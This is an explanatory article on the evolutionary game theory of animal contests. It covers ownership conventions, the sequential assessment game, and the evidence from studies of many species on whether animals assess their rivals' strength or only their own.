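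Even rare mistakes about ownership leave the rule under which owners win as the only stable one, provided that owners gain at least slightly more than intruders from winning and both bear the same cost for each moment they wait. The hawk-dove game lacks this effect because C, the cost of losing, is a fixed injury. In a war of attrition, an intruder has to impose the cost by waiting, and mistakes mean that some intruders actually have to wait.

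The equilibria depend on what the rivals are uncertain about. In Nalebuff and Riley's model, rivals are unsure only of each other's valuations, and there is a continuum of equilibria, which Nalebuff and Riley contrasted with Hammerstein and Parker's results.

### Mistakes that only intruders make

Intruders may be more likely than owners to mistake their role. An owner that has spent all morning in its territory is unlikely to take itself for an intruder, but a new arrival may not know that another animal was there first. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues therefore assumed that owners always know their role and that intruders sometimes believe they are owners. They name an owner's temporary absence as one cause of this mistake.

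They found that this kind of mistake can broaden the conditions under which Bourgeois is stable in a single meeting. With the hawk-dove payoffs used so far, mistakes favour Bourgeois only relative to the opposite rule, anti-Bourgeois, and only when the prize is valuable. If V = 9 and C = 10, anti-Bourgeois breaks down once intruders are mistaken in more than about 5% of contests, whereas Bourgeois survives until they are mistaken in about 82%. Under anti-Bourgeois, a mistaken intruder holds back, so the more often intruders are mistaken, the more often an owner that breaks the rule by escalating keeps the resource without a fight. If V = 4, Bourgeois fails first, at 25%, and anti-Bourgeois at 43%.

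Mistakes about ownership also always lead to a fight under Bourgeois, but not under the opposite rule, anti-Bourgeois. An intruder that believes it is the owner attacks under Bourgeois, and the real owner defends itself, whereas under anti-Bourgeois both rivals display and neither is hurt.

Their main model covers repeated meetings over sites such as webs or territories. All animals start without a site, and in each period a searching animal has a fixed chance of finding one. If the site is vacant, the animal settles there. If not, it attacks or leaves, depending on its strategy and its belief about its role. An attacked owner can surrender or fight. The loser of a fight is injured and never searches again. The winner may also be injured, and if so it gives up the site at the next attack. After each period the interaction ends with a fixed probability. When it ends, an uninjured owner gets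 a payoff of 1, an injured owner gets less, and all other animals get nothing.

Dove cannot be stable in this model, because a lone Hawk among Doves takes any site it finds and never loses it. In earlier models of repeated meetings, Bourgeois could evolve only if owners were more likely than intruders to win a fight. When intruders can mistake themselves for owners, it can evolve without that advantage.

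Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues concluded that confusion over ownership does not completely explain why anti-Bourgeois, the opposite of the Bourgeois rule, is so rare. Their result also depends on intruders mistaking themselves for owners. An owner that returned after an absence and took itself for the intruder would make the reverse mistake.

### Two owners in one place

The theory predicts that rivals will fight seriously if both believe they are the owner. But rivals of equal strength may also fight for a long time, because neither can easily tell that it will lose. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to give both rivals a claim to the same place and check that they are not evenly matched.

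Davies, whose speckled wood butterflies appeared to settle disputes by residence alone, tried to create two owners of one sunspot. He released a second male into an occupied sunspot, hoping the owner would not notice, but the owner usually spotted the newcomer and chased it away. He recalled in his interview with Sridhar that he succeeded in only about five cases. When the two males eventually met, they had an "extraordinarily escalated fight", which he compared to two drivers arguing over a parking space. Ordinary disputes involved only a few seconds of circling.

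In the ordinary disputes, some of the males that came down from the treetops must have been about as strong as the owners they met, yet they left within seconds. An even match was not enough to cause a long fight in Davies's wood. But five cases are few, and Davies was so excited by the fights that he did not record who won or which male returned to the sunspot. If he had, he could have checked whether the male that had been there longer usually won.

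His experiment also made the two males more alike in other ways. Both had been sitting in the same sunspot, so both were warm and had had time to learn how valuable it was. If warmth decides these contests, as some later researchers proposed, two warm males should fight for longer than a warm owner and a cold intruder, even if males have no notion of ownership.

A Bug Blog (2011) summarises a cage experiment by Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund in which some male speckled wood butterflies gained experience in a sunspot before a fight. Their fights were longer and more intense than those of the control group, and the experience improved a male's chances of winning even if he had previously been subordinate. These males may have come to regard the sunspot as their own, but the result fits equally well with their simply having become keener to have it.

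*Agonistic display or courtship behavior* defends the theory that these flights are mistaken courtship. On this view, a male that has spent a long time in a place without meeting a predator treats it as safer and chases for longer. This would explain why two males that have both settled in one sunspot chase each other for a long time, even if neither regards the other as a trespasser.

In an earlier experiment, which Maynard Smith and Parker reported from a personal communication, Gilbert gave two rivals much longer to establish ownership. Males of the Californian swallowtail *Papilio zelicaon* hold hilltops, where virgin females go to mate, and a male that arrives at an occupied hilltop normally retreats without a long contest. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on the days between. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and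 they had a long, physically damaging contest before one withdrew.

Maynard Smith and Parker saw no obvious reason why owning a hilltop should make a male stronger or the hilltop more valuable to him, so they regarded prior occupancy as the cue that normally settles these contests. However, the evidence comes from only one pair, and the two males may have been well matched. Two weeks on a hilltop is also long enough for each to learn the place and perhaps to meet females there.

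Hamadryas baboons provide a similar case. Males respected another male's female in Kummer's experiment. But when males were removed from a troop in the wild, other males took over their females, and returning the original males later could lead to fights that settled ownership. The rivals may both have known that the returning male had held the females first and that the new male held them now, but the rule that the owner wins does not specify which of these counts as ownership.

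### Damselflies with a shared territory

The best data come from the damselfly *Calopteryx maculata*, whose males defend territories beside streams. Jonathan Waage studied confusion over residency in this species in 1988. In *Escalated damselfly territorial contests are energetic wars of attrition*, Marden and Waage (1990) manipulated 13 pairs of neighbouring males so that both became residents of the same territory. The males in each pair then fought prolonged, escalated contests.

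Unlike Davies, they measured the contestants. Winning was more often correlated with the fat a male had left at the end of the contest than with his size or the physical traits that affect flight. Males rarely feed while on their territories, so a contest uses up reserves they cannot quickly replace. Young males that had just arrived at the water had the most fat, and immature and older males had the least.

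Confusion over ownership can explain why these fights start, since neither male leaves at the beginning as an intruder normally would, but energy reserves explain who wins. If the males in a pair had been equally strong in every respect that matters, no trait should have predicted the winner.

The separation is not complete, because both males in each pair were neighbours that already held territories and were probably more alike than an owner and a random intruder. Marden and Waage also studied 11 natural contests in which a persistent intruder displaced a resident, and fat reserves were again associated with winning more often than the other traits were. They suggested that high fat reserves allow some males, especially young ones, to overcome the resident's normal advantage. So long contests in this species can occur without both males believing they own the territory.

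Speckled wood butterflies that returned to find their sunspot occupied usually won it back, according to the University of Maryland's *Do ownership conventions really exist?*. In Sweden, they did so after long battles. Confusion over ownership may have caused those battles, but if the rivals had been otherwise equal, each should have won about half the time. The original owners must also have been stronger, more motivated or better at fighting in that spot.

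### What makes an owner easy to recognise

Fights happen when rivals disagree about who the owner is, even if one of them is right. If both mistake their roles in the same contest, they settle it peacefully in favour of the intruder. A cue therefore prevents fights if both rivals read it the same way, even if it is wrong about who came first.

An owner that stays at home can provide such a cue itself. *Buzzing boundaries* (2025) describes caterpillars of the moth *Falcaria bilineata* that defend leaf tips by vibrating. In 18 staged encounters, undisturbed residents signalled about 1.6 times a minute. The rate rose to about 7 when an intruder was on the leaf but outside the territory, and to about 24 when the intruder entered it, which happened in 8 trials. Intruders also signalled, but much less, at about 2.5 times a minute inside the territory. The caterpillars did not bite or push each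 other.

Both caterpillars signal, so it is the difference in their signaling rates that identifies the owner. A caterpillar that signals nearly ten times as often as its rival is unlikely to be confused about its role, although the rival may also use the difference to judge how hard the resident is prepared to fight.

A signal like this stops when the owner leaves, and a vacant place can fill quickly. In *Territorial Behavior and Dominance in Some Heliconiine Butterflies (Nymphalidae)*, Benson, Haddad and Zikan describe male butterflies in the Brazilian state of Pará that patrolled sunny corridors 10 to 15 metres long for one to three hours a day. Wandering males took over an empty corridor within about 5 to 20 minutes. A lasting mark, such as a scent or a built structure, can keep signalling ownership during an absence that long, provided newcomers can tell an old mark from a fresh one.

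Place and time can also help settle ownership. These butterflies returned to the same corridors every day, and marked residents of two species won all 149 fights that Benson and colleagues observed. They could also evict newcomers that had settled while they were away. A few minutes in an empty corridor evidently did not give a newcomer an equal claim, perhaps because the resident was stronger, or because it knew the place from previous days and would not give it up.

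A boundary between neighbours divides a contested area into two territories with different owners. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that when two neighbouring birds each retreat while in the other's territory, their behaviour probably depends on earlier encounters between them. These birds don't have to work out who arrived first each time they meet. A stranger has no such history, so it has to judge from what it can see.

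Time in residence works best as a cue if a long stay changes how the resident behaves. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior* reports that in the hairstreak butterfly *Chrysozephyrus smaragdinus*, males that have held a territory for longer tend to chase their opponents for longer and to win, whatever their physical characteristics. An intruder can't see how long the resident has been there, but it can find out how long the resident will keep chasing. By then it has already used time and energy on a contest that a clear sign of ownership would have prevented.

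## How can rivals learn who is stronger before the fight becomes costly?

When ownership doesn't settle a dispute, the weaker rival can still avoid a long fight by leaving as soon as it learns it is weaker. If the rivals can't tell by looking, they have to find out during the contest. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled this as a series of rounds, as when two rams butt heads repeatedly. The stronger rival wins each round with probability x. Both rivals know x, but neither knows whether it is the stronger one.

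Winning the contest is worth 10. Losing the first round costs 1, and the cost doubles with each further round, to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The loser of a round can leave or fight on. Maynard Smith and Parker simplified the problem by letting it consider only the round it has just lost, so a strategy specifies from which round on a loss makes the animal leave. They calculated the stable strategies, and the average payoffs below follow from them:

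| Chance that the stronger rival wins a round | Stable behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **95–100%** | Leave after losing round 1 | 4.5 |
| **85–90%** | Leave after losing round 2 | 3.5 |
| **70–80%** | Leave after losing round 3 | 1.5 |
| **50%** | 28% leave after losing round 1, and 72% only after losing round 4 | 0.3 |

The better one round predicts the next, the sooner the loser leaves. In this example, winning the second round is worth 10, losing it is worth −2, and leaving is worth 0. If the stronger rival wins 90% of rounds, the loser of the first round has an 18% chance of winning the second. Fighting on is then worth 0.18 × 10 − 0.82 × 2 = 0.16 on average, slightly more than leaving. If the stronger rival wins 95% of rounds, the loser's chance falls to 9.5% and fighting on is worth −0.86 on average, so the loser does better to leave.

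At 50%, the rounds give no information about who is stronger. In about half of contests, two persistent individuals meet, fight for four rounds and lose a combined 15 over a prize worth 10.

Escalating gradually helps rivals only if they learn something from it. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, the graduated risk game, they learn nothing as they escalate. Each chooses the highest risk of injury it will accept, and the contest escalates until one is hurt or the more cautious rival reaches its limit and leaves. If V, the value of the prize, is less than C, the loss from injury, the stable strategy is to choose the limit at random from a particular distribution. With V = 4 and C = 10, 40% of contests end in injury, and the average loss per contest equals the value of the prize, as in the war of attrition.

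The rams also waste much of what they could learn from the earlier rounds. If every contest lasts three rounds and the stronger ram wins 80% of rounds, it wins 80% of contests when only the last round counts. It would win about 90% if the prize went to the ram that won more rounds.

### The sequential assessment game

Parker argued in 1974 that animals push and display to compare their strength, and that dangerous fights follow when the rivals are too similar for these contests to show who is stronger. Leimar and McNamara point out that he did not specify how the comparison works. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar did so in 1983 with the sequential assessment game, in which rivals gather noisy information about their relative strength round by round.

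Suppose a fight proceeds in rounds. In each round, each rival observes its own strength minus its opponent's, plus a random error that may be large enough to make the weaker rival seem stronger. The two rivals' errors are independent, so they can disagree about who is stronger. Each rival averages its observations so far and leaves if the average is below a threshold set for that round. If both stay, both bear the cost of another round.

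Leimar and McNamara compare this to estimating a mean in statistics. If a single observation has a typical error of σ, the average of n observations has a typical error of σ/√n. The chance that the average favours the weaker rival is therefore

Φ(−d√n/σ),

where d is the size of the true difference and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that the true difference is half the size of the error in one observation. The average then favours the weaker rival 31% of the time after one round, 7% after nine rounds and 2% after sixteen. Halving the difference would quadruple the number of rounds needed for the same accuracy.

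Why not leave as soon as the average is negative? In this example, the stronger rival would then give up 31% of the time after a single round. It does better to begin with a low threshold, so that only a very bad result makes it leave, and to raise the threshold as the average becomes more reliable. The table shows how often each rival's average would be below two possible thresholds, which are in units of σ and only illustrate the principle:

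| Threshold | Weaker rival, round 1 | Stronger rival, round 1 | Weaker rival, round 9 | Stronger rival, round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 31% | 7% | 7% | Almost never |
| **−0.25** | 60% | 23% | 77% | 1% |

With the higher threshold, almost a quarter of the stronger rivals would leave in round 1. By round 9, the lower threshold lets too many weaker rivals stay, because the weaker rival's average has settled near −0.5 and rarely falls below −1.

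The stable strategy in the sequential assessment game is a rising sequence of thresholds. Sun and Just (2004), in *Evolution of strategies in modified sequential assessment games*, used computer simulations to evolve strategies in altered versions of the game. The results matched some of the theoretical predictions but not all. They concluded that the theory had overlooked factors that matter when the rivals have different information.

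### Does an animal have to do statistics?

Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, suggested that limited cognitive ability may prevent some groups of animals from evolving the ability to compare their own strength with a rival's. Fawcett and Mowles (2013), in *Assessments of fighting ability need not be cognitively complex*, replied that very simple mechanisms can make an animal's behaviour depend on its own strength, its rival's, or both.

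*The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* simulates fights in which each individual keeps a running total of the evidence that it is weaker and leaves when the total passes a fixed limit. This rule is simple because the individual doesn't have to count rounds or calculate an average. The fixed limit on the total works like a threshold for the average that rises with each round. With a limit of 3, for example, the individual leaves if its average observation is below −3 after one round, −1 after three rounds or −0.33 after nine.

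The rivals differ in strength by 1 in one of the paper's examples and by 0.3 in another. The weaker rival's total grows by an average of 1 per round in the first fight and 0.3 in the second, so the second fight takes about three times as long to bring it to the same limit.

### Cheap displays before costly ones

In the first version of the game, the rivals have only one way to compare their strength. A 1990 version by Enquist, Leimar and colleagues allows several, which differ in how much effort or risk they involve and how much they reveal.

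Suppose, for illustration, that a display costs 0.1 and a bout of wrestling costs 0.5 but has an error only a third as large. If the difference between the rivals is twice the error in one display, a single display makes the weaker rival seem stronger only 2% of the time, so wrestling instead would cost 0.4 more for little gain in accuracy. If the difference is half the error in one display, the rivals need nine displays, costing 0.9 in total, to reduce the chance of a mistake to 7%. One bout of wrestling is equally accurate and costs 0.5.

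Rivals don't know beforehand how much they differ in strength, so they display first. If a few displays don't show which is stronger, they are probably similar, and wrestling becomes a more efficient way to find out. Contests should therefore fall into phases, starting with behaviour that takes little effort or risk but reveals little. Only rivals of similar strength should go on to behaviour that takes more effort or risk and reveals more. Leimar and McNamara report that contests between males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala* agree with this qualitatively. But contests in some species have no clear phases, and they say it is still unclear from the models when and why phases should occur.

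*The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* assumes that a contest has three phases. Two males display at a distance, then make light physical contact, then fight. The first two phases inform both males about their relative strength, and the contest moves to the next phase only if both want to escalate. If just one does, he wins. Only a fight imposes a cost on the loser, so the weaker male has two chances to leave before he risks injury, provided that the displays are informative.

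### What the game predicts

The sequential assessment game makes several predictions about contests:

- They last longer and cost more when the rivals are more similar in strength.
- They last longer when the prize is worth more.
- The stronger rival wins more often when the difference in strength is larger.
- Intensity stays constant within a phase and rises from one phase to the next.

Selection favours short contests if fighting is costly relative to the value of the prize, if one round reveals a great deal about fighting ability, and if the rivals differ greatly in strength. The University of Maryland's *Sequential assessment* lists most of these predictions for students. Parker and Rubenstein reached similar conclusions in 1981 by comparing how fast rivals gain information with how fast they incur costs.

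The game also predicts that if only the difference in strength matters, two weak rivals should fight for as long as two strong ones that are just as closely matched.

### Giving up without measuring the rival

An animal could also give up based only on its own condition, which biologists call self-assessment. The simplest case is a war of attrition in which each animal has its own time limit. Robert Payne and Mark Pagel's 1996 energetic war of attrition limits energy instead of time. Briffa and Elwood explain that an animal can then be a poor fighter either because its limit is low or because it reaches its limit quickly.

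In the cumulative assessment model from *Gradually escalating fights and displays* (Payne, 1998), each contestant still leaves when its total cost reaches its own limit, but the total now includes any injuries from the opponent. A contestant therefore reaches its limit sooner against a stronger opponent, even though it never judges how strong that opponent is.

The difference between these models is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that three pairs of rivals have strengths of 2 and 9, 2 and 3, and 8 and 9. In the sequential assessment game, let the error in one observation be 2 units of strength, and let the weaker rival leave when its average has at most a 7% chance of pointing to the wrong rival. In the other two models, each animal can bear a total cost of four times its strength, and each round costs 1. In the cumulative model, each animal also loses a third of its opponent's strength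 per round. The contests then last for the following numbers of rounds:

| Strengths of the rivals | Sequential assessment | Energetic war of attrition | Cumulative assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 and 9** | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| **2 and 3** | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| **8 and 9** | 9 | 32 | 8 |

If an animal of strength 2 faces an opponent of strength 9 instead of 3, the contest gets shorter under sequential and cumulative assessment but still lasts 8 rounds in the energetic war of attrition. If both rivals are stronger but still differ by 1, the contest gets longer under cumulative assessment and in the energetic war of attrition, but stays the same length under sequential assessment. However, if stronger animals also injure each other faster, this can cancel out their greater endurance, and the cumulative model then looks much like sequential assessment.

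The models also differ in how much the weaker animal loses. In the first two pairs, it loses 8 in both models with limits, since a stronger opponent only makes it lose the 8 faster. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* makes the same point about real contests, which under either model last until the loser reaches its limit. Under sequential assessment, if an animal also loses 1 per round, the animal of strength 2 loses 1 against the opponent of strength 9, and 9 against the opponent of strength 3. Assessment therefore greatly reduces the weaker rival's losses in an uneven contest but does not reduce them in a close one.

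Briffa and Elwood summarise what the models predict across many contests:

| | Sequential assessment | Energetic war of attrition | Cumulative assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger difference in strength** | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter |
| **Stronger loser** | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| **Stronger winner** | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| **Intensity within a phase** | Constant | Constant, rising or falling | Constant, rising or falling |

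Self-assessment can produce the pattern in the first row even though a loser that ignores its rival can't respond to the difference between them. In random pairs, losers that are close to their opponents in strength are usually stronger than other losers, and stronger losers last longer. The winner's strength matters for a similar reason in the energetic war of attrition, because a strong winner may have beaten a fairly strong loser, while a weak winner can only have beaten a weaker rival.

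Sequential and cumulative assessment therefore make the same predictions about duration in this table, and only the course of the fight can distinguish them. Briffa and Elwood also consider whether rivals should match each other's behaviour, but they state in their text that sequential assessment predicts matching and in their table that it doesn't.

The models also imply different reasons for repeating a display. *Why do animals repeat displays?* distinguishes three rules a receiver might use. If it averages all displays so far, repetition makes its estimate more accurate. If it goes by the largest display, a repetition matters only if it is larger than all earlier ones. If it adds the displays up, every repetition raises the total. A tired animal that displays feebly would therefore hurt its chances under the averaging rule, but not under the other two.

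These rules may lie on a continuum. Fawcett and Mowles expect a contestant's sensitivity to its own strength and to its rival's to vary continuously. Haluts and colleagues (2022) modeled contestants as moving particles that attract and repel each other. Attraction represents a contestant's willingness to escalate, and repulsion represents how intimidating it finds its rival. By changing how these forces depend on the two animals' strengths, they reproduced the trends in contest duration that biologists associate with self-assessment and with mutual assessment, in which a contestant compares its own strength with its rival's.

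### How ownership and the value of the prize change the decision

In a 1987 version of the sequential assessment game, the prize can be worth more to one rival than to the other. The animal with more to gain should accept more rounds and stay despite worse evidence, so its thresholds for leaving are lower. In the earlier example, suppose the weaker rival is an owner that leaves only if its average is below −1, and the stronger rival is an intruder with little to gain that leaves unless its average is above +0.25. By round 9, 7% of such owners and 23% of such intruders would be ready to leave.

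Parker and Rubenstein combine value and strength in a single ratio, V/K, where V is what the resource is worth to a contestant and K is the rate at which that contestant accumulates losses while fighting. Under the common-sense rule, the rival with the lower ratio leaves. Suppose a territory is worth 12 to its owner, which loses 2 per minute of fighting, and 4 to an intruder, which loses 1 per minute. The ratios are 6 and 4, so the intruder should leave even though it is the better fighter.

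Owners may have more to gain than intruders, which lowers their thresholds. If strong animals tend to become owners, being the intruder is also evidence of being weaker, so owners and intruders should use different thresholds from the start.

For example, suppose that owners are stronger by 0.5 on average, and that knowing this is as informative as four rounds of observation. An intruder whose first observation suggests that it is stronger by 1 should then estimate the difference as (4 × (−0.5) + 1)/5 = −0.2, so it should still consider itself slightly weaker. It may leave sooner than an owner that made the same observation, even if it follows no convention about ownership. Leimar and McNamara think owners usually win mainly because they are stronger or more motivated.

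Animals that meet repeatedly can also benefit from one assessment many times. In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, simulated individuals lived in groups of ten and adjusted their willingness to fight each rival based on how earlier conflicts had ended. When the prize was valuable, two rivals fought until one was fairly sure that it was weaker, and from then on it always gave way to the other. The more valuable the prize, the longer they fought and the more reliably the stronger one became dominant. When the prize was worth little, a second outcome was also stable, in which rivals barely tested each other and took turns winning.

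Assessment works only if the weaker rival has a reason to leave once it learns that it is weaker. In the running example with V = 4 and C = 10, a rival should fight only if it has more than a 71% chance of winning, so one that is fairly sure it is weaker should leave. Grafen's desperate floater, which can expect 0.1 offspring without a territory and 10 with one, should fight if it has more than a 1% chance. Even if the stronger rival always won, a floater that was weaker by half the error in one observation would typically need 22 rounds of evidence before it did better by leaving. If it had no prospects at all without the territory, no amount of evidence would make leaving the better choice.

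## Do animals measure their rivals or only themselves?

Contests can last longer when the rivals are closer in strength, whether the animals measure each other or each one simply leaves when it reaches its own limit. The sequential assessment game predicts this pattern, and biologists found it in nearly every species they studied. For about twenty years, they took it as evidence that animals measure their rivals.

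### Fish and spiders

Some of the best early evidence came from *Nannacara anomala*, a small cichlid fish whose males beat their tails at each other and sometimes then grip each other's jaws and wrestle. In *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, Enquist and Jakobsson (1986) paired males that differed clearly in weight. The weight difference predicted the winner very well, and the smaller it was, the longer fights lasted and the more likely they were to escalate from tail-beating to mouth-wrestling. Leimar and McNamara report that the phases of fights broadly match the game's prediction. Their evidence is 102 staged fights between these fish, which Enquist, Leimar and colleagues analysed in 1990.

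The bowl and doily spider offered another good test because biologists could measure what the males were fighting over. Males rarely eat, so the only thing that matters to them is a female's eggs. For his doctoral dissertation, *Competitive Mate Foraging in the Bowl and Doily Spider*, Steven Austad mated females with two males each, one normal and one sterilised with X-rays. The first male to mate fertilised essentially all the eggs, even if a second male replaced him immediately afterwards. Two males that meet before a female has mated are therefore competing for all her eggs, while a male that arrives after another has finished has almost nothing to gain. Austad could compare the males' fights with a game-theoretic model without having to guess what winning was worth. Taylor and Hasson's paper on jumping spiders lists work by Austad and by Leimar on the bowl and doily spider's family among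 the studies in which contests were less costly the more the rivals differed in size.

### Why a large difference makes a short fight

*What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off*, by Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood (Scientific American, 2019), describes a few results that didn't fit. In 1990, Elwood and his colleagues studied amphipods, small shrimp-like animals whose males try to pull females away from each other. Contests lasted longer when the loser was heavier, but the winner's weight made no difference. According to Arnott and Elwood, most biologists dismissed this result as an aberration. Males of the spider *Metellina mengei* pause during fights and stretch out their long front legs, as if to compare them, yet the winner's size had no effect on how long contests lasted.

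Phil Taylor then found the same thing in a jumping spider. In *The mismeasure of animal contests*, Taylor and Elwood (2003) simulated animals that persist according to their own strength alone. The simulated contests were shorter when the rivals differed more in size, although no animal knew anything about its opponent.

Contests can be much shorter between mismatched rivals even when each animal measures only itself. Suppose that strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that animals meet at random, and that each gives up after a number of rounds equal to four times its own strength. If two rivals differ by 9, the weaker one's strength is at most 1 and averages 0.5, so the contest lasts 2 rounds on average. If they differ by 5, the weaker one's strength averages 2.5 and the contest lasts 10 rounds on average. If they differ by 1, the averages are 4.5 and 18 rounds.

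The correlation between the difference in strength and the length of the contest is −0.5, even though the difference has no effect of its own. Such a negative correlation, which was the main evidence biologists had, therefore can't show whether the loser assessed its rival.

### Looking at winners and losers separately

Taylor and Elwood solved this by relating the length of contests to the loser's strength and the winner's strength separately. In the example, every contest that an animal of strength 3 loses lasts 12 rounds, whether the winner's strength is 4 or 9. If losers compared themselves with their rivals, they would leave much sooner against the 9. Biologists usually do this with a regression that estimates the effect of each contestant's strength while holding the other's constant. If only the loser's strength matters, losers are following their own limits. If contests get longer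 with stronger losers and shorter with stronger winners, the outcome depends on both animals' strength.

An early study of stalk-eyed flies relied on the difference in size between rivals and concluded that males compare their eye stalks. When researchers reanalysed the same data with winners and losers separated, only the loser's size affected how long the contest lasted.

The method can also provide evidence against pure self-assessment. In *Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale*, the correlation between the size difference and the length of the fight was −0.47, almost exactly the value in the example for animals that ignore each other. But the regression showed that fights were shorter when the larger fish was bigger, while the smaller fish's size had no clear effect, so these fish were not simply persisting up to their own limits. The larger fish won 20 of the 25 fights with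 a clear winner, so its size was usually the winner's size.

However, that result doesn't prove that the smaller fish assessed the larger one. A strong winner may also shorten a fight by injuring or exhausting the loser faster, as in Payne's cumulative assessment model. Briffa and Elwood listed four species in which fights were longer with stronger losers and shorter with stronger winners: a shore crab, a house cricket, a jumping spider and a killifish. They doubted that any of these species relied purely on mutual assessment. The test is therefore better at ruling out mutual assessment than at confirming it. *What Determines the Duration of War*, which applies these methods to wars between states, likewise rules out mutual assessment if contests last longer with stronger winners as well as with stronger losers.

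Arnott and Elwood suggest two ways to distinguish cumulative from sequential assessment. One is to match rivals for size and test whether large pairs fight for longer than small pairs. The other is to check whether a fight ever returns to less intense behaviour. A positive result on either test would point to cumulative assessment.

In male fallow deer, the rate of jump-clashes, in which two males leap at each other head-on, falls as the fight goes on. Briffa and Elwood consider this compatible with self-assessment but not mutual assessment. House crickets both escalate and de-escalate during a fight, which suggests cumulative assessment.

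Matched pairs can mislead if the match is only approximate and animals perceive differences as proportions. Rivals of size 8 and 9 would then look more alike than rivals of size 2 and 3, so large pairs would fight for longer even if both animals were assessing each other. *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment* examines this form of perception in green swordtail fish.

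### What the combined studies show

*All by myself* (Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes from 36 species. Each effect size is a correlation between contest length and a trait linked to fighting ability, such as body size, in either winners or losers.

When rivals met at random, contests lasted longer if the loser was stronger, but their length did not vary consistently with the winner's strength. When rivals were matched in strength, contests lasted longer between stronger pairs, which the sequential assessment game does not predict. Results were similar for species that fight with and without physical contact. Pinto and colleagues concluded that most species settle contests as a war of attrition, with each animal persisting up to its own limit. But they also found that in most species, behaviour during contests didn't fit the assumptions of war-of-attrition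 models.

A second meta-analysis, *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (2025), examined why species differ in how they assess rivals. Clara Massote and colleagues expected mutual assessment in species with weapons, since an animal that always fights to its limit would accumulate injuries over its life. They kept only traits that predicted who won and added newer studies, which gave them 80 effect sizes from 36 species. Rivals used weapons on each other in 22 of those species.

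The result was the opposite of what the researchers expected. In species with weapons, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, and the winner's strength had no consistent effect, as self-assessment predicts. Among the species without weapons, five fitted self-assessment, five fitted mutual assessment and four fitted neither. This analysis was not an independent check on the first meta-analysis, because 72 of the 80 effect sizes came from that study's database and two researchers worked on both.

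Averages like these can also hide assessment. If the winner's strength has a negative effect in some species and a positive one in others, the average may be close to zero. Pure self-assessment predicts a positive average for winners, about half as large as the one for losers. In the example with strengths between 0 and 10, the winner's strength has a simple correlation of +0.5 with the length of the contest even if losers ignore their rivals, because strong winners can beat stronger losers. An average of zero fits contests in which the loser's strength lengthens the contest about twice as much as the winner's strength shortens it. This calculation holds only for simple correlations between randomly paired rivals, and Massote and colleagues derived some of their values from regressions. It still suggests that the lack of a pattern in the winner's strength is weaker evidence for pure self-assessment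 than it seems.

### Why armed animals might ignore their rivals

Massote and colleagues suggest that animals may be unable to gather information once in physical contact, or that those with larger weapons may also be better at withstanding a rival's weapons. In fiddler crabs, for example, males with stronger claws also have a stronger covering on the part that rivals grip. A third possibility is that weapons evolve where losing is disastrous, so the weaker animal has nothing to gain by leaving. This resembles Grafen's argument about floaters.

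Fig wasps fit this last explanation. In some species, wingless males fight with their jaws over the females inside a single fig. Moore, Obbard and colleagues (2008), in *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp*, cut open figs and watched 18 fights in one of these species, *Sycoscapter* sp. A. The male with longer jaws won 14 of them. The pairs that fought were no more evenly matched than random pairs from the same fig, which suggests that males did not avoid clearly stronger rivals. Fights lasted 27 seconds on average, and longer when the loser had longer jaws. Thirteen of the losers were injured, but none of the winners were. By contrast, damselflies that lose a mating site can look for another or mate in other ways, and some damselflies do assess their opponents.

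Arnott and Elwood suspect that intelligence matters too. Sea anemones, which have only a simple nerve network, appear to use self-assessment, while cuttlefish use mutual assessment. But if intelligence were the main cause, closely related species should follow similar rules, and both meta-analyses found little sign of that. Fawcett and Mowles also argued that very simple mechanisms can make behaviour depend on a rival's strength.

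### One animal, several rules

In *Further mismeasures of animal contests* (2019), Kenneth Chapin, Paulo Peixoto and Mark Briffa argue that it is a mistake to classify each species as assessing either its rivals or only itself. They argue that assessment can vary between individuals, between contests and even within one contest, as the opponent and the opportunities for gathering information change.

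Mangrove killifish seem to change their rule during a contest. During the displays before a fight, a fish is more likely to leave the larger its opponent is. Once fighting starts, the fish appear to learn nothing more about each other. In hermit crabs, the rule depends on the role. An attacker strikes its shell repeatedly against another crab's to drive it out, and its own condition determines when it gives up. The defender responds to how vigorously the attacker strikes. Pigs use mutual assessment but need experience of contests to do it well.

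The killifish also raise a problem for the meta-analyses. If clearly weaker animals leave during the displays, the fights that follow are between rivals that could not settle the contest by assessing each other. A study that measured only those fights would find self-assessment, even though assessment of rivals had prevented most other fights. Moore and colleagues similarly pointed out that staged contests may leave out an early phase in which rivals assess each other.

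Briffa, Lane and colleagues' *Using ternary plots to investigate continuous variation in animal contest strategies* places species along a line instead of in two categories. At one end, the loser decides using only its own strength, and at the other, using only its rival's. Mutual assessment in the usual sense is the midpoint, where both count equally. For example, if a fight lasted 7 seconds longer for each extra unit of the loser's strength and 3 seconds less for each extra unit of the winner's, the species would be 30% of the way from the first end to the second. Male amphipods may be somewhere in this region, since they probably know more about themselves than about their rivals. There is some evidence that losers in one species each of salamander, cricket and cichlid fish use only information about their opponent, but biologists dispute how to interpret it.

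Adding the value of the resource turns the line into a triangle, with a corner for contests in which only the value matters. An animal's position in the triangle shows what the length of its fights depends on, which is not always what the animal knows. A cricket that gives up because a strong rival exhausts it faster would appear near the middle of the line without having assessed anything. Parker (2019), in *So we all choose our own assessment rules*, lists four variables that may matter in a contest, each rival's strength and each rival's valuation of the resource, but the triangle includes only one of the two valuations.

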